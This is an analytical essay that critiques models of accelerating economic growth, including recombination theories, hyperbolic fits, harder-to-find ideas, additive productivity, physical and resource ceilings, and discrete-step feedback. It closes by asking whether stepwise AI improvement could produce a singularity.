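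Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested Kremer's p of 2, which may well be too high, when any p above 1 gives super-exponential growth. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be over. But he didn't think episodes made another acceleration unlikely, since Hanson had used them to predict an even faster one. Garfinkel largely accepted this. He wrote that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though that figure doesn't specify when it would happen.

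Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration, which seems about right for the whole period since 10,000 BCE. For the period before 1500 alone, Garfinkel's argument is more convincing, because plausible errors in one or two figures could create or remove the trend. Growth is clearly far faster now than in any ancient period, but the data can't show whether it rose smoothly or in steps. A date such as 2047 therefore depends much more on the choice of model than the narrow range around it suggests.

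### How the loop broke

The Malthusian half of the loop stopped working when higher income no longer led to larger families. In Kremer's fuller model, the loop itself can cause this. Population takes time to respond to better technology and can grow only so fast. If the limit is 2% a year and land's share of income is a third, income per head starts to rise once technology improves by more than about 0.7% a year, because population can't grow fast enough to offset the gain. At first, families raise more children as they get richer. Beyond some level of income they have fewer, because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child.

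This shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives is called the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to the slowdown in population growth that followed. Extra output now mostly raises living standards and no longer produces more people, which removes one of the links that made growth accelerate. When fitted to population, Roodman's model gives a median explosion date of 2175, more than a century later than when fitted to output.

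The loss of that link explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why income per head in the richest countries has risen so steadily since the late nineteenth century. The usual explanation is that the number of researchers has grown at a roughly constant rate. Under this explanation, that growth just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas in the ideas production function.

Roodman finds this unconvincing as a general theory. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, with no matching fall in the growth of income per head. This is partly because researchers are a small and rising share of the population, so their number can grow much faster than the population does. More schooling has also raised output per worker directly, and Americans use ideas from other countries too. But neither the share of people who do research nor years of schooling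 can rise forever. The steady growth of the past century and a half may therefore be a temporary balance between rising research effort and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Growth would slow if the number of researchers grew more slowly. It would speed up if machines could do research, because extra output could buy more of them even though it no longer leads to more people.

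## Whether recombination explains the hockey stick

In the Malthusian loop, growth accelerates because more people have more ideas. Combinatorial models attribute the acceleration to technology itself, because every new item gives inventors more to combine. In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl and colleagues claim that once this process began, at least two thousand years ago, it was enough to make the Industrial Revolution inevitable. They support the claim by fitting their model to world output and US patents. The fits show that recombination could have produced a curve of roughly the right shape, but they are weak evidence that it did, and the theory doesn't explain why the takeoff began in Britain around 1800.

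### A takeoff without a special cause

Scholars have credited the Industrial Revolution to Calvinism, England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, the exploitation of workers, inherited traits and a new respect for commerce, among other things. In their 2018 paper, Koppl and colleagues call their explanation "deflationary" because it requires none of these, only tinkering, talk and trade. People moved stone well beyond the range of a single group 130,000 to 140,000 years ago, which suggests that exchange networks already existed. In Koppl and colleagues' account, it was largely an accident that the takeoff happened in England.

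To get from goods to output, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

Y = M K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

Y is world output, K is capital, L is population and M is the number of kinds of goods, which here takes the place of productivity. The model starts in year 1 with 50 kinds of goods (88 in another version). P, the common probability that scales all the success rates, is about 0.0006. People save a quarter of output, and 6% of capital wears out each period. Koppl and colleagues chose these values to match total world output up to 2015. Someone who ran simulations for the project describes the fit as almost perfect in a ProSocial World account.

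Part of that fit comes from the model's inputs. Koppl and colleagues feed in historical estimates of population, which grew about 40-fold over the period. The model itself accounts for output per head, which by their figures is now 11 to 17 times its level before the Industrial Revolution.

The model probably does worse on output per head than on total output. Most new goods come from sets of four, so M grows at a rate roughly proportional to M⁴ and rises as the inverse cube root of the time left before the explosion. If the explosion is due early this century, M should have doubled by 1800, and output per head should have risen two- to threefold. But Koppl and colleagues report that world income per head fluctuated between about $450 and $700 until the Industrial Revolution, and was only about $870 in 1870. A fit to total output can hide this problem, because most of the growth in output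 before 1800 came from population.

The timing of the explosion also depends heavily on the starting number of goods. At the published values, the count explodes after about 65 periods if it starts at 50, but after only about 15 if it starts at 88. Both starting values can match the same history only if something else changes as well, such as P or the length of a period.

### Goods are not output

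Koppl and colleagues argue that new goods must raise output, because people won't usually make something new unless it is worth more than what they would have made instead. This is a reasonable argument that the effect is positive, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. The equation assumes that having twice as many kinds of goods makes the same workers and machines twice as productive.

That assumption gives implausible results with realistic counts. In this model, richer economies also accumulate more capital, so long-run output per head rises as M^1.5. An 11- to 17-fold increase in output per head then requires only five to seven times as many kinds of goods, or about 250 to 330 if there were 50 at the start. ProSocial World guesses that there were about a thousand kinds of tool 12,000 years ago and that there are millions of technologies now. A thousandfold increase in variety would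 multiply output per head by about 30,000. The M that fits world output is therefore an index of productivity rather than a literal count of goods, and the fit doesn't test whether the variety of goods followed the same path.

Diamond gives examples of productivity and variety moving separately. Henry Ford's assembly line greatly raised the output of nearly identical cars without adding a new kind of good. An iPhone replaced Diamond's mobile phone, music player and camera. Koppl and colleagues could count the assembly line as a new item, but M would then include methods as well as goods and be even harder to measure.

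### Patents and parts

The patent comparison is about how unevenly later inventions descend from earlier ones. A patent's descendants are the patents that cite it, the patents that cite those, and so on. Sergi Valverde, who co-wrote *Explaining Technology*, traced them through several million US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. Most had few descendants and a few had very many. The distribution followed a power law with a slope of 1.30, which means patents with ten times as many descendants were about a twentieth as common. ProSocial World reports that simulations of the TAP equation gave slopes from 1.10 to 1.35, depending on the parameters.

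The agreement is some evidence for the equation, since nobody built it to reproduce citations. But the range is fairly wide, many other growth processes produce power laws, and citations depend partly on how the patent office works. Diamond cites research showing that examiners add about 40% of the citations in US patents, and that more experienced examiners add fewer.

Koppl and colleagues also say their model explains why tools have become more complex, from one-piece stone tools to cars with about 30,000 parts. Diamond objects that the simulations never combine more than four goods at once, so nothing in them could have more than four parts. This objection is weak because each of the four goods can itself be a combination, as Diamond half concedes in a footnote. A better objection is that tools sometimes become simpler. Electric cars, for example, have fewer moving parts than petrol cars.

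### Four series, four rules

Bellina and colleagues apply the theory more widely, to world population, economic output, US patents, and milestones in the history of the universe and life. They choose a different rule for each.

| Series | Growth rule | Resulting curve | Fitted singularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modis–Kurzweil milestones | All combinations of milestones | Pace of milestones follows a hyperbola | 2058 |
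| Panov milestones | All combinations of milestones | Pace of milestones follows a hyperbola | 2016 |
| Population, 1000–2020 | Pairs of people | Hyperbola | 2084 |
| Output, 700–2018 | dK/dt proportional to K^(3/2) | Proportional to 1/(t\* − t)² | 2048 |
| US patents, 1800–2020 | All combinations of technology codes | Exponential in the number of codes | None |

(K here is output, not capital.)

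For milestones, Bellina and colleagues allow every combination because they know of no specific mechanism. It's hard to see what combining milestones means physically, since the formation of the Milky Way and the first flowering plants are not parts that anyone could put together. The fitted success parameter is 0.67 for one list of milestones, 0.84 for the other, and about 0.00004 for patents, so the theory constrains it very little.

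Bellina and colleagues base their population rule on reproduction rather than invention. They reason that people reproduce in pairs, so population should grow with the number of possible pairs, roughly proportional to N². But a woman in a population of a billion doesn't have twice as many children as one in a population of 500 million because there are twice as many possible partners. The fit is also loose. They make the curve pass through the actual population in 2020, but with their published parameters it gives 1.5 billion people in 1750, about twice Kremer's estimate, and 2.7 billion in 1900, when there were about 1.6 billion. It then predicts growth of about 120 million people a year after 2020. Actual growth from 2020 to 2023 was about 75 million a year, yet they describe the prediction as agreeing with the data.

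For output, their derivation doesn't involve combining goods. They start from the Malthusian idea that output grows in proportion to K × N, then use the observation that population has roughly followed the square root of output, which turns K × N into K^(3/2).

It is also unclear what the output series measures. It is GDP per head in the text, but total GDP summed over 169 countries in the chart and the data description. The value given for 2018 is $3,400 trillion, some thirty times the size of the world economy. If the unit were thousands of dollars instead of trillions, 3,400 would be about right for the sum of 169 national figures for GDP *per head*, averaging $20,000 each. If the series is that sum, part of the rise reflects more countries having records in later years.

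The growth forecast also contains a mistake. Bellina and colleagues calculate growth of about 3.6% in the year after 2018, close to the 3% they give as the actual rate, but their printed solution leaves out a factor of 2. A curve proportional to 1/(t\* − t)² that is 27.7 years from its singularity grows at a rate of 2/27.7, or about 7% a year.

The patent model measures time in technology codes instead of years. Each new code makes more combinations possible, so the number of patents per new code rises exponentially. For 2020, when there were 160,586 codes, the formula gives 821 patents per new code. Codes increased roughly linearly until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over the years too. The model avoids a singularity, but it takes the growth of codes from the data instead of explaining it. Causation could also run the other way, if examiners create new codes because patents have accumulated.

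Bellina and colleagues are rightly sceptical of their own singularity dates. The Panov date had already passed when they published. They repeat an illustration from the 1960 *Doomsday* paper, in which Charlemagne, using population data up to the year 800, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon only 30. Their margin of error for the population date is 0.6 years, yet the date is nearly 60 years later than the 1960 paper's. The margin reflects scatter around the chosen curve and excludes uncertainty about whether the curve is right.

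### Why a good fit doesn't identify the cause

Growth proportional to N² follows from Kremer's loop, in which more people have more ideas, from Bellina and colleagues' model of pairs of people, and from a version of the TAP equation in which inventors combine goods two at a time. All three produce the same hyperbola, so even a perfect fit couldn't show which mechanism was at work. A long, smooth curve contains little information for its length, because two or three numbers are enough to describe it, far fewer than the nine in Koppl and colleagues' model.

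In the 2023 book, Koppl and colleagues call their good fit "strong evidence" for the model, and say it is all the more impressive because the assumptions are so simple. Diamond also objects that they chose values that would produce the fit, and that they have no independent evidence that P is anywhere near 0.0006. This seems right. A more convincing test would estimate the success rates from something other than the output curve, such as records of what inventors tried and how often it worked. Another would fit the model only to data up to 1700 and check whether it predicted what came next.

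### The missing entrepreneur

Diamond's main complaint is that the model has no role for what people decide to do. In the TAP equation, a successful combination joins the economy automatically. One of his examples is QuikClot, a product that stops severe bleeding. An engineer named Frank Hursey discovered that zeolite, a common mineral, helped blood to clot. He wrote to ten companies, got a single scornful reply and gave up. The product reached soldiers only because Bart Gullong, a salesman whom Hursey had hired to sell something else, spent years getting round patent problems and opposition within the US Army.

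Koppl and colleagues could answer that cases like this are one reason P is so low. Biographies of inventors are also better evidence that someone mattered to a particular product than that nobody else would soon have made something similar. Elisha Gray, for instance, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876 as Alexander Graham Bell. Still, if P depends on how many people behave like Gullong and whether they are allowed to, a theory with a fixed P leaves out much of what determines the pace of innovation.

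### Why Britain came first

In the year 1000, China had more technologies than England, so it had more possible combinations. Diamond argues that the theory therefore seems to predict that an industrial revolution would happen first in China. Diamond also argues that the theory cannot explain why Britain led France in industrial technology in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when inventors in both countries presumably had much the same technologies to combine. France had more people than Britain, and its science was at least as good.

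Other explanations do better on this point. Diamond cites the economist Douglass North, who stressed the development of secure property rights in England, and Justin Yifu Lin, who argued that China's civil service exams drew ambitious people away from invention and business. Deirdre McCloskey credits a change in culture that gave merchants and inventors dignity. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that because British wages were high and coal was cheap, machines that burned coal to save labour became profitable in Britain first. Hahn's *Technology in the Industrial Revolution* emphasises that machines also needed labour, raw materials, finance and markets before they could change anything.

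There was only one first industrial revolution, so it's difficult to tell these causes apart. Diamond thinks several were necessary at once, which is plausible but even harder to test.

Unified growth theory, which the economist Oded Galor developed with David Weil and others, is closer to the combinatorial account because in it, too, slow progress eventually causes a takeoff. In their model, faster technological change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them more, and better-educated people speed up technological change further. This explains why birth rates fell after incomes rose. Koppl and colleagues acknowledge that their own model doesn't explain this, but they object that theories like Galor's are vague about where new technology comes from and assume fairly modern markets and deliberate investment in research. The two approaches are compatible,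 since recombination could supply the technology in a model like Galor's.

Koppl and colleagues' best reply to the question about Britain is that they did not set out to answer it. They say takeoff could have happened elsewhere or at another time, and they accept that seizing property can hold back innovation. They retell a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor checked that nobody else knew the secret, then had him killed to protect the value of gold.

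But this reply gives institutions a bigger role than the word "deflationary" suggests. In the model, the wait for takeoff is inversely proportional to the success rate P. If takeoff happens about 2,000 years after the starting date, a society whose success rate is 10% lower throughout waits roughly 220 years longer, which is about as long as the time since the Industrial Revolution. So even if recombination made a takeoff inevitable, small differences in laws, culture or prices could still have decided which country industrialised first and in which century.

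## Harder ideas, growing complexity and finite resources

A constraint on innovation can lower the growth rate, stop it from rising, or set a ceiling on technology or output. People often confuse these effects because each can look like a slowdown at first. The demographic transition and the cost of testing combinations can end acceleration without setting a ceiling. The constraint with the best evidence is that ideas are getting harder to find, which lowers the growth rate unless research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. Growing complexity has much the same effect. Physical resources set a ceiling, but it may be so high that growth could accelerate for a long time before reaching it.

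### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues measured how hard ideas are to find by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, a ratio they call research productivity. In most cases, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of male graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired.

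The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. Chip density has grown by about 35% a year since 1971, but sustaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on which spending across the industry is counted.

| Area | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity |
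| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | × 23 | ÷ 41 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | × 6 | ÷ 12 |
| Cotton yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | × 9 | ÷ 5 |
| Cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | × 14 | ÷ 5 |
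| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | × 24 | ÷ 25 |

For drugs, the output is the number that US regulators approve each year. For diseases, the output is years of life saved, and the effort is the number of published clinical trials. Cotton is the only exception, and only when the count includes pesticide and herbicide research.

Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. In 1985 it saved more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people for each published trial, compared with just over 1 in 2006. Ideas in a field may therefore get easier to find before they get harder. The number of published trials is a rough measure of effort, since scientists can publish more without doing proportionally more research.

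Measurement error of this kind cannot easily explain such a large overall decline. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues tried two other ways of converting spending into researchers. These lowered β for the US economy to about 2.5, from 3.4 in their 2017 draft, and left it at 0.2 for chips.

Harder ideas lower the growth rate of technology but don't limit how far it can advance. If β is 3 and the number of researchers is fixed, technology grows with the cube root of time, so each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. It has actually doubled its effort about every 16 years, and productivity growth has fallen somewhat.

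Roodman points out that an economy can grow explosively even as ideas get harder to find if it invests part of its output in research, because a larger economy can pay for a more difficult search.

### Equal steps instead of equal percentages

Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by percentage gains in productivity, so they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. The distinction matters if productivity grows by equal amounts rather than equal percentages.

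According to Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022), US total factor productivity has risen by nearly the same amount every year since the Second World War. If its 1947 level is set to 1, the yearly increase is about 0.0245, so the annual growth rate fell from about 2.5% to half that after 40 years. Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to the years from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict productivity up to 2019. The straight line stayed close to the actual figures, while the exponential's predictions were far too high. Across 23 countries, ten-year forecasts from the exponential model had errors 30% to 60% larger than those from the linear model.

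The size of the step has rarely changed. Philippon finds one break in the US since 1890, around 1930, after industry had adopted electricity on a large scale. British GDP per head has two earlier breaks, one between 1650 and 1700 and one around 1830. Most of the acceleration in these series therefore comes from a few increases in the step, with roughly linear growth in between.

Under additive growth, productivity keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Output per head rises by increasing amounts because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, but its percentage growth rate also falls towards zero.

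One objection is that the additive model's recent success comes mainly from the assumptions about random errors. A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites an analysis that reached this conclusion and found that exponentials fitted longer series better. Callum Jones and colleagues, who include Philippon, have since tested more flexible versions of both models. The additive model still did better, though the data up to 1960 were inconclusive. Their main test still assumes errors of constant absolute size in one model and constant percentage size in the other, so the objection has some force, but it doesn't explain why the exponential forecast overshot so badly after 1983.

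Callum Jones and colleagues infer that β is close to 1 for the economy as a whole. This would follow if research effort had stayed constant, because when β is 1, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by equal steps. But if effort grew 4.3% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, equal steps mean that each researcher contributed less and less. With λ = 1 and average productivity growth of 1.5% a year, β would then have to be nearly 4. Additive growth is therefore compatible with ideas getting much harder to find. The main uncertainty is how fast effort grew, because formal research spending leaves out much innovative work, especially before the Second World War.

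### Whether new products restart the clock

The growth rate could also stay flat despite more research if researchers spread out over more products. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers working on 100 products, and ten researchers can improve a product by 2% a year. If both numbers double, each product still has ten researchers and improves by 2% a year. Growth has not risen, even though ideas are no harder to find.

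Bloom and colleagues tested this explanation on narrow cases such as corn and computer chips, and found that research productivity was falling within single products. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025) respond in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* with a model in which research productivity falls for every product but not for the economy as a whole. In the model, established firms make small improvements to their products until they run out of ideas and leave the market. New firms replace them with new technologies that have plenty of room for improvement. Long-run growth is constant even as the population grows.

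The economist Philip Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, agrees that the case studies can't rule this out. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge a loophole of this kind, in which the number of people inventing new products stayed constant while all the extra researchers worked on existing ones. They consider this unlikely because they know of no model that explains why a growing population would divide its researchers like that.

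In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in economics research. They used software to sort about 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. For 62 of the topics, the share of articles rose to a single peak and then fell. Lasting new combinations of topics appeared at a steady rate, and measures of quality based on citations and wording did not decline. Aghion and colleagues conclude that ideas get harder to find within a topic but not in economics as a whole.

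The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The number of publishing economists grew by 4.7% a year, so a steady flow of new combinations means far fewer per economist. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, this would be falling research productivity. The number of articles grew by only 3.2% a year, which implies that articles per author fell by almost two-thirds over the period. Aghion and colleagues attribute this gap to economists publishing more in journals outside their sample. A topic's falling share is also poor evidence that its ideas are running out, because the number of articles on a typical topic kept rising after its share peaked.

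Trammell has a more basic objection to models in which products multiply. In most of them, researchers could speed up growth by working on fewer products. If the 1,000 researchers in the example concentrated on ten products, each product would have 100 researchers and might improve by 20% a year. In these models, a large enough quantity of the old goods can make up for the lost variety, so people would be much better off. Any country could have tried this, so it is hard to believe that such a large gain was available all along. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards.

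The models can avoid this result if adding researchers to the same product soon yields almost no further progress. In an extreme case, no team, however large, could improve a product by more than a fixed percentage a year. That would limit how far growth in the efficiency of making each product could accelerate, but the 2026 paper describes such severely diminishing returns as empirically questionable. Trammell's best guess is that harder ideas explain most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher.

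Two recent studies of US firms suggest that the problem may arise after discovery. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* tracks patenting firms over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research has risen. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, however, since firms can change how readily they file. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses productivity instead. It finds that the returns to research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that innovations seemed to become obsolete sooner as rivals replaced them. Research could then be more effective for each firm while adding less to the economy, because more of it replaces other firms' earlier work.

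### The burden of knowledge

Ideas might get harder to find because researchers have more to learn first, as Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each generation of inventors has to learn a field from scratch before reaching its frontier. As the frontier advances, they can study for longer, which leaves less of their careers for inventing. They can also specialise more narrowly, but then they need larger teams to cover the same ground.

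Benjamin Jones found signs of both in US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and average team size grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields.

These trends are too slow to account for most of the decline that Bloom and colleagues report. A delay of 0.6 years per decade shortens a 40-year career by 6 years, or 15%, over a century. If teams had grown by 17% per decade for seven decades, each invention would need about three times as many people. Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold fall in research productivity over roughly that period. Specialisation may have other costs not included in these figures, such as inventors failing to notice useful ideas outside their fields.

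The burden of knowledge also doesn't grow with every discovery. A better theory can replace many separate facts, and an engineer can use a chip without knowing how to make one. If the burden kept growing, it would lower research productivity, as a higher β does. It would set a ceiling only if training eventually took up a whole working life and teams could no longer compensate.

*Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), by Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, bases a broader argument on Tainter's theory that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, and that each addition eventually brings less benefit for the resources it uses. Research follows the same pattern if scientists answer the cheap, general questions first and are left with narrow, expensive ones. The paper found that US patents per inventor fell by more than 20% between 1974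 and 2005, with declines in new fields such as biotechnology as well as in old ones.

Patents per inventor can fall simply because teams have grown, so this evidence partly overlaps with Benjamin Jones's. Later work found, by contrast, that patents per unit of research spending have risen. Neither measure accounts for the patents' value. The argument is strongest as a warning about the long run. If returns keep falling, societies can maintain growth only by devoting more people and money to research, and the share of either that goes to research cannot rise forever.

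### When every part affects the others

The design of a technology can also slow its improvement. In *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011), James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and colleagues modelled a technology as a set of linked components, each with its own cost. An engineer who changes one component also has to change the others that depend on it. Each attempt works like this:

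1. The engineer picks a component at random.
2. It and the components that depend on it, d of them in all, get new random costs.
3. The engineer keeps the new versions only if their total cost is lower than before.

Suppose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If d is 1 and the current cost is 0.1, a new version has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If d is 3, all three new costs have to be low at once. Once the total cost is small, halving it again cuts the chance of success by a factor of 2^d. Each halving therefore takes about 2^d times as many attempts as the one before.

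| Components that change together (d) | Attempts needed for each halving of cost, compared with the previous one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |

This has the same form as the ideas production function. If A is 1 divided by the cost and attempts replace research labour, then β equals d. With a fixed number of attempts per year, progress keeps slowing. If the number of attempts per year grows exponentially, the cost falls exponentially in the long run, but at only 1/d times the rate at which attempts grow.

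Components that can't be changed without changing many others improve slowly and become bottlenecks. But this kind of complexity doesn't have to increase as technology advances, because engineers can choose designs with fewer links between components. For example, standard connections let a manufacturer improve a computer's screen without redesigning its processor.

The model produces the power-law fall in costs that researchers often find in real industries, but so do other models. It's also difficult to measure d separately from the rate of improvement it is supposed to explain. The simplest version can't produce a β below 1, so matching the estimate for chips would require a different distribution of costs. The model sets no limit on improvement, because costs can approach zero, but real products have a minimum cost if they need some irreducible amount of material or energy.

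### Accelerating towards a ceiling

The standard model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic curve:

dA/dt = g A (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate when A is very small. Growth is nearly exponential at first. The gain per year is largest when A reaches half the ceiling and then shrinks towards zero, which gives the curve an S shape. But the percentage growth rate falls from the start, and is 10% below g when A reaches a tenth of the ceiling.

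A logistic curve therefore never accelerates in the sense that matters for super-exponential growth. Acceleration becomes possible if the equation combines a ceiling with stronger feedback. For p = 2 it is

dA/dt = k A² (1 − A/K)

The percentage growth rate is now kA(1 − A/K). As A rises, kA rises and (1 − A/K) falls, so the growth rate increases until A reaches half the ceiling, K. With p = 1.55, close to Roodman's estimate for world output, the growth rate peaks when A is about 35% of the ceiling.

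In the following examples, A starts at 1 and growth starts at about 1% a year.

| Ceiling K | Peak growth rate per year | Year of peak | Level in year 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.5% | 102 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 25% | 103 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 2,500% | 100 | 10.0 |
| None | Unlimited | – | 10.0 |

With a ceiling of 10,000, growth is almost identical to an ordinary hyperbola for the first 90 years. The ceiling prevents a singularity, but the growth rate still rises 2,500-fold before the ceiling has much effect. Someone who knew only that a ceiling existed couldn't tell whether growth would accelerate slightly or enormously. Data from the early years wouldn't help much either, because a distant ceiling barely affects early growth.

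### How high the physical ceiling is

Waste heat is one physical limit on growth. Almost all the energy people use eventually turns into heat, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating it into space. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, waste heat alone would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 400 years. This warming doesn't depend on greenhouse gases, so clean sources such as nuclear fusion would also cause it.

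The limit would matter well before the oceans boiled. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 180 years. That would add roughly as much heat as is now trapped by the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Solar power largely avoids the problem because it uses energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but after about 380 years of this growth, energy use would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

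A limit on energy use limits output only if each dollar of output needs some minimum amount of energy. The energy used per dollar has been falling, and nobody knows how far it can fall. Even if it fell no further, capping energy use at 1% of absorbed sunlight would let energy use and output grow about 60-fold. In the p = 2 example, a 60-fold ceiling would let growth accelerate from 1% to about 15% a year. Waste heat therefore rules out centuries of ordinary exponential growth in energy use on Earth, but not a large acceleration of output this century.

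Moving industry into space would avoid the Earth's heat limit, but the speed of light would still restrict growth. The volume of space people can reach within t years is proportional to t³, so growth can't outpace a cubic curve forever, as a comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* points out. This rules out endless exponential growth, though it sets no fixed ceiling on the economy's size. If the economy grew in step with the reachable volume, its growth rate would be 3/t, or 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years.

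### Using up the resources

K is constant in these equations, as though growth had no effect on the resources that support it. Roodman tried the opposite assumption. In his main model, the economy produces output from labour, capital, skills and technology, and reinvests part of the output in each of them. He then added natural resources as another input. Roughly,

change in resources = natural renewal − depletion

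where renewal is proportional to the remaining stock and depletion is proportional to output.

While the economy is small, resources renew faster than it depletes them. They accumulate, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years in Roodman's simulation. Output then grows so fast that it depletes resources much faster than they can recover. Since production needs resources, output collapses too. The constraint has almost no effect during the acceleration and then reverses it, whereas in a logistic curve it slows growth gradually.

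Roodman doesn't offer this simulation as a forecast. The model fixes the rate at which output damages resources, but people can respond to shortages by switching to cleaner energy or recycling materials. The simulation is more useful as a counterexample to the argument that hyperbolic models must be wrong because they predict infinite output. It shows that a model can reproduce a long acceleration without making that prediction.

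### Cities that must keep innovating

*Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues, presents a model in which innovation repeatedly postpones a collapse. They found that larger cities produce more per person. In US data, the number of new patents rises with city population to the power of about 1.27, and total wages rise with population to the power of about 1.12. A city twice as large therefore has about 21% more new patents and 9% higher wages per person. Larger cities also need less infrastructure per person, such as road surface and electrical cable.

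They then assumed that a city uses its resources to support its existing inhabitants and to add new ones:

E dN/dt = Y₀ N^p − R N

N is the population, Y₀N^p is the city's total resources, R is the amount needed to support one person for a year, and E is the amount needed to add one person. If p is below 1, the population follows an S-curve and levels off. If p is above 1 and the city starts with enough resources to grow, its population heads toward a singularity. No real city has unlimited resources, so growth has to stop before then, and Bettencourt and colleagues expect stagnation and collapse to follow.

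A major innovation can prevent this by changing the conditions of growth and starting a new cycle. But the time until the next crisis is roughly proportional to N^(1−p), so it gets shorter as the city grows. With p = 1.15, a city ten times as large has about 71% as long. Growth can continue only if major innovations arrive faster and faster. If each cycle multiplied the population by ten, even an endless series of cycles would last only about 3.4 times as long as the first.

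The evidence for the crucial exponent is weaker than the equation suggests. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Cosma Shalizi, 2011) reanalysed income and output in US cities and could not distinguish a power law from other curves, including a logarithmic one. City size also explained relatively little of the difference in output per person. In addition, the model applies a pattern found across cities of different sizes at one time to the growth of a single city. New York may be more productive than a small town because it attracts finance and other specialised services, so the town would not necessarily follow the same curve if it grew.

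## Whether growth in discrete steps can become infinite

Resource limits can stop growth at some level. Delays in feedback also constrain growth, because an AI system can't help build its successor until it exists. Even if nothing limits how capable AI can become, this delay rules out a singularity unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks toward zero. Capability could still rise very far and very fast.

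### The same rule with and without steps

The equation dA/dt = A² gives the p = 2 hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If A = 1 at t = 0, it becomes infinite at t = 1. This can happen only because every gain in the equation, however small, immediately contributes to further growth.

Now suppose the gains arrive only at the end of each unit of time:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

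The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and then about 10^13. The number of digits roughly doubles with each step, so growth is double-exponential. But A is finite at every step, because only finitely many steps came before it and each added a finite amount. The TAP equation never reaches infinity for the same reason.

With ten steps per unit of time, each adding A²/10, the result is closer to the continuous curve:

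| Time | Continuous | Ten steps per unit | One step per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | Infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 2 | – | 6 × 10^103 | 6 |

The ten-step version has reached only 6.1 at the date of the singularity, but by time 2 it has grown to a number with 104 digits.

A continuous equation approximates growth well as long as A takes much longer to double than the feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are usually too short to notice. But many feedback loops in AI research take months or years.

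### The integral test

For a continuous equation dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

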